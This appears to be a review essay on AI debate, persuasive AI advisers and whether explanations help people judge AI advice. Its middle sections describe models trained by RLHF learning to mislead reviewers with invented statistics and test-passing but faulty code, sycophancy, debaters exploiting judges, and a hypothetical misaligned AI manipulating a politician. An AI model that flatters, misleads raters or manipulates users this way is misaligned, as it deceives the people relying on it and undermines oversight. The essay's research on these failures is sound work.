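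Barnes's example is a debate about whether a very large number is prime. Suppose the number has 600 digits and is the product of two large primes. Bob knows it isn't prime, because quick tests can show this without finding the factors, but the judge doesn't understand those tests. Alice says it is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of her 1,000 claims is false, but neither she nor Bob knows which, since nobody can factor a number that large. If Bob picks a range at random, he has a 99.9 per cent chance of challenging a true claim, in which case Alice will win.

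Practical advice could have the same structure. An adviser might defend a fifty-year economic plan with an argument of a thousand plausible steps. The opposing adviser might have good reason to think the plan would fail but be unable to say which step was wrong.

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out that the original debate scheme could require the honest debater to carry out an exponential number of steps, which soon becomes impossible as problems grow. They designed debates that the honest side can win in a number of steps that grows much more slowly, even if the dishonest side can use exponentially many.

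The same three researchers addressed tangled arguments in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). Alice, the prover, still breaks her argument into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, now gives a probability that each claim is true instead of having to find the false one. Alice can then win only by showing that one of his probabilities is wrong. In the example, Bob can give every claim a probability of 99.9 per cent. Alice can't exploit this, because she doesn't know which claim is false either. A set of 1,000 such claims will contain one false claim on average, so the judge has no good reason to believe that the number is prime.

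This protects the judge from tangled arguments by making them unpersuasive, but it also makes some sound arguments unpersuasive. Bob might assign the same probabilities if all 1,000 claims were true but neither debater could verify them. The guarantee therefore applies only to stable arguments, meaning roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't overturn the conclusion. It is unclear how many of the arguments behind valuable advice are stable.

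### Debaters who exploit the judge

An honest debater may find the flaw in an opponent's argument and still lose because the judge doesn't accept that it is a flaw. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. If one debater opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, the other may be unable to change the judge's mind. In Carro and colleagues' main debate condition, some people began with the wrong general belief about a topic, such as that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Reading the debate raised their accuracy from 20 to 44 per cent, so most of them still chose the false statement.

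AI judges have other weaknesses. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. The researchers stopped this by limiting objections to between 50 and 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a subtle error. They think debaters will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them. In a further test, they rewarded the critic for persuading the judge of the truth, whichever side that favoured. It made slow progress, although the same model could more easily learn to tell right solutions from wrong ones.

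Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues (2026) argue that a dishonest debater can win by exploiting a judge's systematic errors, and that a jury whose members make different errors may be harder to exploit. Suppose that a false argument fools each of three judges 30 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, it fools a majority 21.6 per cent of the time. If all three make the same errors, the figure stays at 30 per cent, and adding more judges who make those errors doesn't help.

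Carro and colleagues' experiments with AI judges offer some support for mixed juries. When seven different AI judges, drawn from a pool of five models, discussed a debate, their accuracy rose from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent. With seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9 to 48.1 per cent. In panels of three copies, a judge that alone held the right answer abandoned it 26 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a judge that alone held a wrong answer. In mixed panels these figures were roughly reversed. The judges in mixed panels also had different made-up personalities, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped. The debaters also hadn't been trained to exploit these particular judges, which is the threat a mixed jury is supposed to counter.

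### Deception chess

Judges may also be too weak to follow the arguments. In 2023, members of LessWrong tested this with chess. A weak player faced a computer opponent with the help of three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make them lose. *Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game. The weak player, Alex, won without working out whom to trust, and at the end thought it 70 per cent likely that one of the liars was the honest adviser. The liars had given mostly good advice for the first half of the game to gain Alex's trust, and one of them talked Alex out of a mistake that the honest adviser had recommended. Later, the honest adviser suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but everyone found this suspicious and Alex played something else.

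Max, who was new to chess, lost the second game. The gap in skill was larger this time, and the advisers could seldom discuss more than a move or two ahead, so they argued from general principles. The honest adviser found it harder to justify good moves this way, since the liars could appeal to principles too. At the decisive moment, a liar urged Max to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted this was a terrible blunder, but Max took the rook at once and lost his queen on the next move. Two informal games can't establish much, and these were unlike a proper debate because the liars outnumbered the honest adviser. Max was also short of time, struggled with chess notation and thought there was only one liar.

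## The view that the most persuasive advisers deserve the least trust

Max lost his queen because a lying adviser was more convincing than the honest one. Supporters of debate hope to design it so that persuasive skill helps the judge, but others think the skill itself is dangerous. If an adviser could talk someone into almost anything, that person has little reason to believe what it has just talked them into. On this view, people should trust such an adviser less than one that argues badly.

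### What training on approval rewards

Companies train most chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their ratings, and the chatbot learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an answer is correct, whether people with limited time judge it correct, and how highly the reward model scores it. Developers want correct answers, but the training rewards only the score.

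Rewarding a model for raters' approval rather than for correctness makes little difference when raters can easily judge its answers. A rater who can check a multiplication will reject any wrong product, so the model can win approval only by being right. But if a rater has three minutes to judge an answer about a long document, a wrong answer with a confident argument may score as well as a right one, and a better argument raises the score whichever answer it supports. On the hardest questions, arguing better may also be easier than finding the right answer, so more training could make people more confident in the answers without making the answers more accurate.

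The best-documented example is flattery, which researchers call sycophancy. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma and colleagues found human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. Training on these preferences sometimes led models to agree with users at the expense of truth. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become too flattering to be reliable.

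Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes flattery worse. In their idealised account, training multiplies the probability of each possible answer by

e<sup>β × reward</sup>

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. Suppose that a user states a false belief, and that before training the model agrees with it 30 per cent of the time and corrects it 70 per cent of the time. If every agreeing answer scores one point more than every correction, the model will agree 54 per cent of the time when β is 1, and 76 per cent when β is 2. If corrections scored one point more, training with β at 1 would instead reduce agreement to 14 per cent. Training therefore amplifies a preference that the reward model has already learned from the raters. In experiments,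 Shapira and colleagues found that reward models favoured agreement on some questions but not on all of them, so flattery isn't an inevitable result of RLHF.

Raters can also reward vagueness. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports an experiment in which RLHF greatly increased the share of a model's answers that received the top rating, to more than 80 per cent. In a test where the model advised shoppers, it also used more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements) after RLHF.

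### When being convinced is evidence

Suppose an adviser argues for a claim that you think is as likely to be true as false. You know from experience that it convinces you 80 per cent of the time when it is right and 20 per cent when it is wrong. Out of 100 such claims, you will accept 40 of the 50 true ones and 10 of the 50 false ones, so once it has convinced you, you should be 80 per cent confident that the claim is true.

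A more skilful adviser convinces you 98 per cent of the time when it is right and 90 per cent of the time when it is wrong. Out of 50 true claims and 50 false ones, you will accept 49 true and 45 false, so being convinced should leave you only about 52 per cent confident. You have learned almost nothing, though you may feel surer than you did with the first adviser. You learn more when this adviser fails to convince you, since only one in six of the claims you reject will be true.

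The calculation works for any pair of rates:

odds after being convinced = odds before × (rate when right ÷ rate when wrong)

The first adviser multiplies the odds by 4, and the second by about 1.09. Persuasive skill isn't in itself a reason for distrust. An adviser that convinced you 98 per cent of the time when right and 5 per cent when wrong would be more persuasive than the first on true claims, and you could be 95 per cent confident in what it convinced you of. The most persuasive advisers deserve the least trust only if skill narrows the gap between these two rates, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

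The ratio of the rates matters more than the difference between them. An adviser that convinces you 10 per cent of the time when it is right and 2 per cent when it is wrong has the same eight-point gap as the skilful one. But if you start at even odds, you can be 83 per cent confident on the rare occasions when it convinces you. The slogan is partly true, because an adviser that can convince you of 90 per cent of its false claims can never raise your confidence from even odds to more than 53 per cent, however well it argues for true ones.

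You can still rely on a skilful adviser's answers when it has a good track record. If it has been right 95 per cent of the time on questions of this kind, you should start out 95 per cent confident in its answer, and being convinced by its argument should raise that only to 95.4 per cent. Nearly all of your confidence comes from the record, so you can give the adviser's eloquence almost no weight. On moral questions and long-range strategy, where there is no record, you could judge the adviser only by its eloquence.

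### An experiment and a failed replication

Wen and colleagues ran the first experiment on whether ordinary RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to people even when nobody intends to deceive them. One model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. Reviewers had the passage and three minutes to decide whether the model was right. Another model wrote programs, and computing or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to test them.

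RLHF raised the reviewers' approval by between 6 and 14 percentage points, but correctness hardly changed. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) notes that in one setting approval rose by 9.4 points while correctness fell by 1.8. On the reading questions, the share of wrong answers that reviewers accepted rose from 41.0 to 65.1 per cent with one reward model and from 46.7 to 70.2 per cent with another. For programs, it rose from 29.6 to 47.9 per cent. Reviewers who tested programs spent slightly longer on the RLHF-trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't being lazy.

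The trained models learned to invent more convincing evidence, such as statistics that sounded authoritative. Their programs were harder to read and more likely to pass the few simple tests a person would think of. One program passed every test its reviewer wrote, but only 26.8 per cent of the full set. The untrained model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3 per cent, and its clearer layout let the reviewer see where the mistake was.

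Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in this experiment. The training software had cut the passages so short that the model lacked the text it needed to answer 86 to 88 per cent of the reading questions. The reward model was never given the passages, so it couldn't reward the model for being right. The model could therefore learn only to make its answers sound right.

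Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. The newer model's accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, with no sign that it was exploiting the reward model. They repeated only one of the three settings and didn't rerun the study with human reviewers, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers had also become more convincing. They also found shortened text in the programming task, but would be surprised if it explained most of the effect there.

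Wen's team replied in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?* that the conditions were realistic, because real raters also lack time to check long documents and companies with limited computing power often shorten texts. The point about raters' time is reasonable, but it doesn't justify hiding the passage from the model that has to answer questions about it. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in ordinary RLHF. The faults they found are too large for its figures to be treated as typical.

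Even so, the two experiments fit the training argument fairly well. Training produced conviction but not accuracy when the reward model couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones, and it produced accuracy when the reward model had the evidence. Chandna and colleagues restored the text to both models at once, so neither experiment covers the case that matters most for opaque advice, in which the adviser can find the answer but the judge can't recognise it. Kenton and colleagues' mathematics experiment comes closer, since their model learned to fool a weaker judge, but that judge was another AI model.

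### Trust earned on easier questions

Much of the worry about persuasive AI concerns advisers that people already have good reasons to trust. Barnes (2021), in *Risks from AI persuasion*, imagines an assistant that gives correct information about everyday matters, where users would notice mistakes. They come to think of it as wiser than their friends and consult it on questions where they would not notice mistakes. Users like to hear strong arguments for what they already believe and weak ones for the other side, so an assistant trained on their feedback learns to supply both. Barnes considers it much easier to train a system to persuade than to explain correctly, and regards this as a special case of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people actually want.

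Barnes is not sure the danger is large. Attempts to change people's politics through brief contact have had small effects, and only about 5 per cent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democrat from 2011 to 2017. She guesses persuasion is perhaps a tenth as serious a threat as more familiar ways AI could escape human control. She worries mainly because persuasion has always been limited by how much time one person can spend on another. An AI companion or assistant could spend months with each user and have as much influence as an opinionated, charismatic spouse.

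*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a 2026 LessWrong post, describes how such an AI might persuade a busy politician to distrust a longtime human adviser. The politician once ignored the AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. The AI now says that the human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A think-tank report, a remark from the chief of staff and many letters from constituents all seem to support this, but most of this evidence comes directly or indirectly from the AI. When the politician asks for the case against the accusation, the AI supplies the weakest counterarguments it can find. Because so many of the AI's earlier surprising claims turned out to be true, the politician has no particular reason to doubt this one.

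An adviser could do similar harm with good intentions. It might sincerely try to work out what is right, reach a mistaken moral theory and defend it so well that nobody can resist. A developer could easily build such a system by asking professional philosophers to grade its arguments. Moral philosophy has no answer key, so the training would reward arguments that philosophers find persuasive. If a society then made irreversible decisions based on the theory, it might never discover the mistake.

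In his essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who proposed a drastic revision of ancient history, and finding him convincing. The rebuttals were just as convincing, and so were the replies to them. Alexander concluded that if false arguments in a subject persuade him as easily as true ones, he should ignore the arguments and believe what the experts believe. In the terms of the calculation above, his two rates were equal, so being convinced gave him no reason to change his mind. This defence works for ancient history, where he can defer to historians, but it is less useful when the best expert is the AI system whose arguments he is trying to resist.

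Persuasive systems might also undermine beliefs that have nothing to do with them. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* argues that once convincing but unreliable arguments are common, people have less reason to trust anything they came to believe through argument. Philosophers call this undercutting defeat. For example, someone who learns that a red light is shining on a wall loses their reason for thinking that the wall is red, even though it may well be red. In *Sophistry on steroids?*, McKenna (2025) thinks that some fears about persuasive AI are overblown, and worries most that a few powerful organisations could supply most of the arguments people use to discuss politics and morality.

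### Deferring to competence

A commenter on the LessWrong post replies that most of this has little to do with persuasion. Human technical advisers are often biased, for instance by exaggerating threats from their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much or too little, but democracies have survived this. The commenter expects AI advisers to cause similar trouble until decision-makers have to defer because they can no longer follow what is happening, even when advisers argue against each other. The problem then is the temptation to defer to a competent adviser on every strategic question.

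The LessWrong post replies that AI systems will have more influence than human advisers because they will also summarise documents and conversations and decide what a politician sees. But it concedes that an AI might not need to be especially persuasive, since its influence would come mainly from its past successes and its control over information.

The commenter seems to be right about the politician. After so many correct answers, an AI that never argued for anything could have done much the same damage by answering "your adviser is undermining you", so making it less eloquent wouldn't have helped. The politician needed to know whether the AI's success in predicting infrastructure failures was any evidence of its honesty about colleagues. Defenders of track records face the same difficulty when an adviser moves to a new field.

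A second reply is that good advice is useless unless somebody believes it. Max's honest adviser was right about the rook, but it made no difference. Similarly, when Wen and colleagues trained models with rewards only for correct answers, the models became more accurate, but people's approval rose only slightly or even fell. On the reading questions, the model had never learned to explain itself well, and reviewers often answered that they were unsure. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, welcomes persuasive AI partly for this reason. Stafford thinks its power comes from conversation, the ordinary way people change each other's minds, and that only the number of conversations a machine can hold at once is new.

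Refusing to listen also makes people wrong more often, though how much more depends on the adviser. Someone who ignores the first adviser in the example and guesses will be right half the time, whereas someone who accepts whatever convinces them and rejects the rest will be right 80 per cent of the time. With the more skilful adviser, who can argue almost anyone into anything, listening raises accuracy only to 54 per cent, so ignoring the arguments makes little difference. Alexander accepts that somebody has to keep taking strange arguments seriously, because otherwise nobody would discover that the experts were wrong.

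### Limits on advocacy

A developer could build an adviser that gives answers and probabilities but doesn't argue for them. Barnes suggests training models to be truthful, neutral and well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80 per cent likely happen about 80 per cent of the time. This would satisfy people who think a proven record is enough, but not those who want reasons. A ban on arguing would also be hard to enforce, since an adviser can lead people to a conclusion just by choosing which true facts to mention.

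People could also require the adviser to put as much effort into the opposing case as into its own. The politician in the story asked for this and got deliberately weak arguments, so a separate system should probably make the opposing case. The LessWrong post recommends using systems with conflicting goals and not letting copies of one AI share a large memory across a government. But like debate, this helps only if the truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. Where it isn't, two skilful advocates will leave people as uncertain as before, or make a settled question look open.

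Developers could also change the rewards by asking a model questions with known answers and penalising it whenever it convinced a rater of something false. The model should then convince people less often when it is wrong, but just as often when it is right, as the calculation requires. Kim and Lee applied a penalty of this kind to their translator on mathematics problems. Ideally, a model trained this way would also stop making convincing errors about ethics or strategy, where nobody has the answers. But it might instead learn to recognise the kinds of question developers can check, and avoid convincing errors only on those.

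Shapira and colleagues propose a narrower correction, the smallest penalty on agreement that stops training from increasing flattery. In the example of the user with a false belief, taking one point off each agreeing answer would keep agreement at 30 per cent. This penalty does nothing about errors that convince people without flattering them. Legal bans on manipulation may also miss such errors, because a sincere but mistaken adviser might not be manipulating anyone.

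If developers can't prevent convincing errors, they might try to detect them from a model's internal activity. One such detector had been almost perfect at catching flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to sabotage its work. When Wen and colleagues tested it on their own RLHF-trained model, it did little better than guessing. One possible reason is that a model can learn to write programs that pass a reviewer's tests without internally representing that the programs are wrong.

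## Whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad

Any radiologist who learned that a program had diagnosed pneumonia from the word "portable" would have rejected the diagnosis. People who say that advice must come with reasons hope that explanations generally help people accept good advice and reject bad advice. People who think a proven record is enough expect much less from explanations, and would rather tell a doctor how often the system is right. If the worry about persuasive advisers is justified, explanations may make people accept more advice of every kind, including wrong advice.

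### Scoring right and wrong advice separately

In a typical experiment, participants answer a question alone, see an AI system's answer, and then answer again. Some also see an explanation, either with the system's answer or in a later step. Researchers use questions with known answers and make sure the system gets some wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 recent studies, and 20 of them had participants answer before seeing any advice.

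Participants who agree with a system haven't necessarily relied on it, because they may have chosen the same answer before seeing its advice. Schemmer and colleagues, who ran the experiment on hotel reviews, therefore look only at cases where the participant's first answer differs from the system's. They measure how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to the system's right one, and how often people who start with a right answer keep it when the system is wrong.

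Accuracy alone can be misleading, because it can rise even as people get worse at telling good advice from bad. Suppose that a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 75 per cent of the time, and that people accept 70 per cent of its right answers and 60 per cent of its wrong ones. They will be right 62.5 per cent of the time. If an explanation makes them accept 80 per cent of all answers, right or wrong, their accuracy rises to 65 per cent. If the system were right only half the time, the same explanation would lower their accuracy from 55 to 50 per cent.

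### Accepting more of everything

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people who had experience with used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. A language model that was right 75 per cent of the time advised them, and half also saw its explanations. The explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0 to 37.7 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance.

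Participants who saw explanations were right about 65 per cent of the time, three percentage points more than those who did not. But they would have been right 75 per cent of the time if they had accepted all the advice, and the explanations mostly led them to accept more of it. Participants were 1.17 times as likely to accept right advice as wrong advice without explanations, and 1.20 times as likely with them. In both groups, therefore, whether a participant accepted the advice was almost no evidence of whether it was right.

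Some participants also saw two separate verdicts from the model, one based on the photographs and one on the car's specifications. When the two verdicts agreed, showing them raised acceptance of right advice from 70.8 to 80.0 per cent and lowered rejection of wrong advice from 37.5 to 25.0 per cent. The researchers had chosen the cars so that agreement did not indicate a right answer, and both verdicts came from the same model. Showing conflicting verdicts made no difference. This raises a concern about Ross's proposal to check whether AI systems agree, since people may treat agreement as confirmation even when it doesn't indicate that the advice is right.

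Even a neutral explanation can make people rely more on AI advice without making them more accurate. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, asked 320 people to judge from short profiles whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a language model's prediction, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Accuracy was about the same in every group. People followed the predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. The extremely persuasive explanations had less effect, perhaps because their exaggerated language put readers off.

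Explanations can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In one of the experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked 27 students to find the missing panels in visual patterns. The students were right 37.0 per cent of the time alone, 49.8 per cent after seeing the system's answer, and 48.8 per cent after seeing an explanation as well. Their average confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 out of 5 when they saw the explanation, though they had no good reason to feel surer. Both the rise and the group were small.

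Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept both correct and incorrect recommendations from an AI system. A 2022 meta-analysis by Schemmer and colleagues found that AI advice improved people's decisions, but that adding explanations did not improve them further on average.

### Explanations that people can check

In a 2023 study using mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made advice easier to check. If a system's advice is only that a maze has a way out, people have to solve the maze to check. If the system also highlights a path, they can follow it and see whether it runs into a wall. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cites this study and Bansal's as examples of conflicting findings.

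Fok and Weld (2023, *In Search of Verifiability*) try to reconcile these findings by arguing that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the answer. The way out of a maze, like the factors of 8,051, is hard to find but easy to check, so an explanation that highlights the path lets the person check it without having to trust the system.

Most explanations in these experiments list the facts that influenced the system most, or highlight the words it gave most weight to, which doesn't let people check whether its advice is right. A judge who learns that a program predicted another arrest mainly because of the defendant's age knows more about the program, but still can't tell whether this defendant will be arrested again. According to Fok and Weld, whether the list is faithful to how the program reached its prediction hardly matters for such a decision.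 They accept that faithful explanations may help engineers find faults or predict how a system will behave elsewhere.

Fok and Weld's evidence is a table of 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanation let people verify the answer, and each time the person and the system together did better than either did alone. In 21 of the other 24, the person and the system together did not do better than either alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did when people saw the system's recommendations and confidence without explanations. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

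The best recent evidence that explanations can help people both accept good advice and catch bad advice comes from an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, along with answers from a language model that got six of them right. Students who saw only the answers accepted 62.5 per cent of the right ones and corrected 27.5 per cent of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's explanations accepted 89.2 per cent and corrected 47.5 per cent. They answered 72.5 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 60 per cent for the model alone. However, each group had only 20 students.

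The result seems to support Fok and Weld, because a reader can compare a written argument with the wording of the question. But they had classified the written explanations in Bansal's logic experiment as not allowing verification. Another group of Cohen's students saw expert explanations from that experiment and was right 55.5 per cent of the time. Perhaps the language model's arguments were easier to check than the experts', but nobody measured this. If researchers can't say in advance which explanations allow verification, Fok and Weld's thesis can be made to fit almost any result.

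The thesis is still plausible, and discouraging for anyone hoping to explain opaque advice. Fok and Weld think that in most tasks, no kind of explanation makes advice easy to verify. For example, highlighting a path on the Go board could not have let Michael Redmond confirm that move 37 was good.

People who can't verify an answer may still notice a flaw in its explanation. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanations contradicted themselves or when the model cited sources. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reports that other studies found few people open the sources, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from checking them.

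### Showing the model's reasoning

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and companies often show users a summary of it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested whether this helps people who can't check the answer themselves. They recruited 125 people who had finished high school and gave them science and mathematics problems from a difficult entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. The participants knew the subjects but not well enough to solve most of the problems. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

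| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 53% |
| Answer and summary of the reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Answer and full reasoning | 76% | 55% |
| Answer and argument for it | 75% | 58% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, showing people the full reasoning raised their acceptance of right answers by 15 percentage points and of wrong answers by only two. These results are more favourable to visible reasoning than the paper's conclusion that it persuades people without informing them. People who saw the reasoning judged 60.4 per cent of the answers correctly, the same as people who saw arguments for and against. Those who saw both sides accepted fewer wrong answers, an advantage that matters more when mistakes are harmful. But each percentage in the table comes from about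 100 judgements by 25 people, so differences of a few points may be due to chance.

In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that developers and teachers should discourage people from asking models for reasons at all. They say written reasoning makes a system seem able to think, so people who already believe that machines are more objective or intelligent than they are may defer to it. They did not test this experimentally, and the results of Palod and colleagues are too mixed to justify such sweeping advice.

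Lack and colleagues identify a difficulty that is especially serious for opaque advice. In an earlier study, some participants saw an explanation that contradicted known medical facts and decided that "the model must know something I don't". That inference was wrong, but it would not always be. A strange reason is usually a sign of error when the adviser is no better than its user, but it may be a discovery when the adviser is much better, and the user may have no way to tell which it is.

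### False and scrambled explanations

People do not always judge explanations by their content, so bad explanations can do harm. In a 2019 experiment by Eiband and colleagues, even explanations with no useful content could increase trust. In 2025, Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations from language models changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. An adviser that is free to invent evidence has more ways to sound convincing than one limited to the facts.

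An explanation can also be wrong when the advice is right. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. Eight doctors chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the system's recommendation, and finally with an explanation added. On average, their doses differed from an expert panel's by 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 with the recommendation and 0.89 with the explanation. The last improvement could be due to chance, but the doctors' confidence rose at every step, from 7.18 to 7.79 to 8.49 out of 10.

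In ten cases the researchers scrambled the explanations without telling the doctors. They kept the list of factors, such as blood glucose and earlier doses, but shuffled how much each had supposedly raised or lowered the recommended dose. Experts confirmed that none of the scrambled explanations made medical sense. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, and doctors with one to three years' experience were particularly vulnerable.

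This suggests that doctors responded to the content of the explanations, not just to their presence. It is less clear that the scrambled explanations made their doses worse, because the measure of benefit combined the dose's accuracy with the doctor's confidence. A doctor who sensibly became less confident after reading a scrambled explanation would have scored lower, even if the dose was just as accurate. With eight doctors and ten cases, the experiment can't separate the effect on accuracy from the effect on confidence.

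### Specialists, junior doctors and lay people

Larger reviews of medical studies also find mixed effects. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, reviewed 45 studies, each with at least 30 health professionals. Of the 13 that measured whether explanations improved performance, five found an improvement, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made doctors more likely to accept wrong recommendations. But two others found that doctors trusted the system less when it gave an explanation for a wrong recommendation, which is the effect that people who demand reasons hope for.

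In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, 53 of which dealt with explanations or ways of showing uncertainty. Benefits appeared in 38 of these 53, often when the system marked the suspicious part of an image or showed similar cases. Such explanations show a doctor where to look, so they may help for the reason Fok and Weld give. In 22 of the studies, some kinds of explanation made the work more tiring or led to overreliance. Some studies reported both benefits and problems.

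Expertise seems to protect people from bad advice. Two studies in Jackson and colleagues' review found that experts were less likely than non-experts to follow wrong recommendations. Lack and colleagues describe experiments by Xu and colleagues on diagnosing skin conditions, in which a language model's explanations made lay people more likely to accept its mistakes, while experienced doctors were better at resisting them. Strong and colleagues hypothesize that less experienced doctors may gain the most from AI help and also be the most likely to accept its errors.

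Experts don't always use explanations well. Jackson and colleagues mention a study in which the experts who found explanations useful did worse. In another, explanations helped experts but not non-experts when the system was uncertain. This may be because experts need a reason to look closely, while non-experts wouldn't know what to look for.

Experts' advantage helps little when the advice goes beyond what any expert knows. A dermatologist can reject a bad argument about a mole because dermatologists already understand moles. When nobody in the profession understands a system's reasoning, even the best specialist may be in the same position as the people who judged the entrance exam, able to follow the words without knowing enough to tell whether the answer is right.

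### Whether people use a record any better

These results support relying on an adviser's record instead, but people often misuse records too. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that a model that consistently gave bad advice still persuaded people 61 per cent of the time when they were unsure of their own answers. Its success rate fell to 21 per cent, not significantly above chance, only when people were very confident in their first answer and saw feedback showing that the model kept being wrong.

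Showing people the system's probability for each answer instead of an explanation doesn't always help them either. In Cohen and colleagues' second experiment with visual puzzles, students who saw the probabilities caught 37.5 per cent of the system's errors, compared with 16.2 per cent for students who saw written explanations, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. But on the LSAT questions, the language model often gave wrong answers a very high probability, and students who saw these probabilities were right 47.0 per cent of the time, slightly less often than those who saw only the answers.

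A fixed rule might use probabilities better than people do. Cohen and colleagues calculated how a program would have done on the puzzles if it had accepted the system's answer whenever the most probable answer was far enough ahead of the next, and had otherwise kept the student's. It would have been right 69.5 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the students who saw the probabilities and decided for themselves. The researchers worked this out afterwards from the same students' answers, so the rule still needs a proper test. If the result held up, it would support giving people less discretion, which many people who demand reasons would dislike.

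Making people think before they see the advice is more promising. Raees and Papangelis report that reliance improved in studies that made people put in some effort of their own or gave them a second opinion. Warnings may do less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a test with 400 people in which a permanent disclaimer and two other measures sometimes reduced overreliance but generally failed to improve appropriate reliance.

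### Conditions that laboratories leave out

Advice in these experiments is wrong far more often than advice from a good system would be. The used-car system erred in a quarter of cases, the puzzle and LSAT systems in four out of ten, and the exam system in half. Researchers need these errors to measure whether people catch them. But if a doctor's system errs once in 200 cases, explanations have to keep the doctor alert through 199 correct recommendations. In Dell'Acqua's experiment, recruiters with the more accurate system put in less effort, which suggests that this could be difficult.

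The participants and stakes in these experiments also differ from those in real use. In 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were lay people or online workers, and seven studies used simulated advice instead of a working AI system. Even in Jackson and colleagues' medical review, only two of 45 studies took place in real clinics. An online worker who accepts a wrong answer loses a few cents, so experiments may understate how carefully people read explanations when a patient's life is at risk. They may also overstate it, because a busy doctor has less time to read. Most sessions are too short to show whether people gradually learn which explanations to distrust.

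Experiments on accepting advice also do not address two of the strongest arguments for giving reasons, which are that engineers need them to find faults and that people like Kyle Behm need them to challenge decisions.

The most important case missing from this research is advice that is better than any participant could produce or assess. Researchers usually avoid it because they need to know which advice is right. They could test it in Go and chess by taking moves recommended by a program much stronger than professional players, planting some bad moves among them, and asking professionals to choose between the moves with and without explanations. A still stronger program could then score their choices.

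## Whether an explanation reports the system's real reasons

Engineers looking for a fault need a faithful explanation, one that gives the system's real reasons, and so does anyone trying to predict what an AI adviser will do next. Nobody has a list of those reasons to compare an explanation with, so researchers test faithfulness indirectly, usually by changing something and checking whether the system's behaviour changes as the explanation implies.

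### Sharing the credit among inputs

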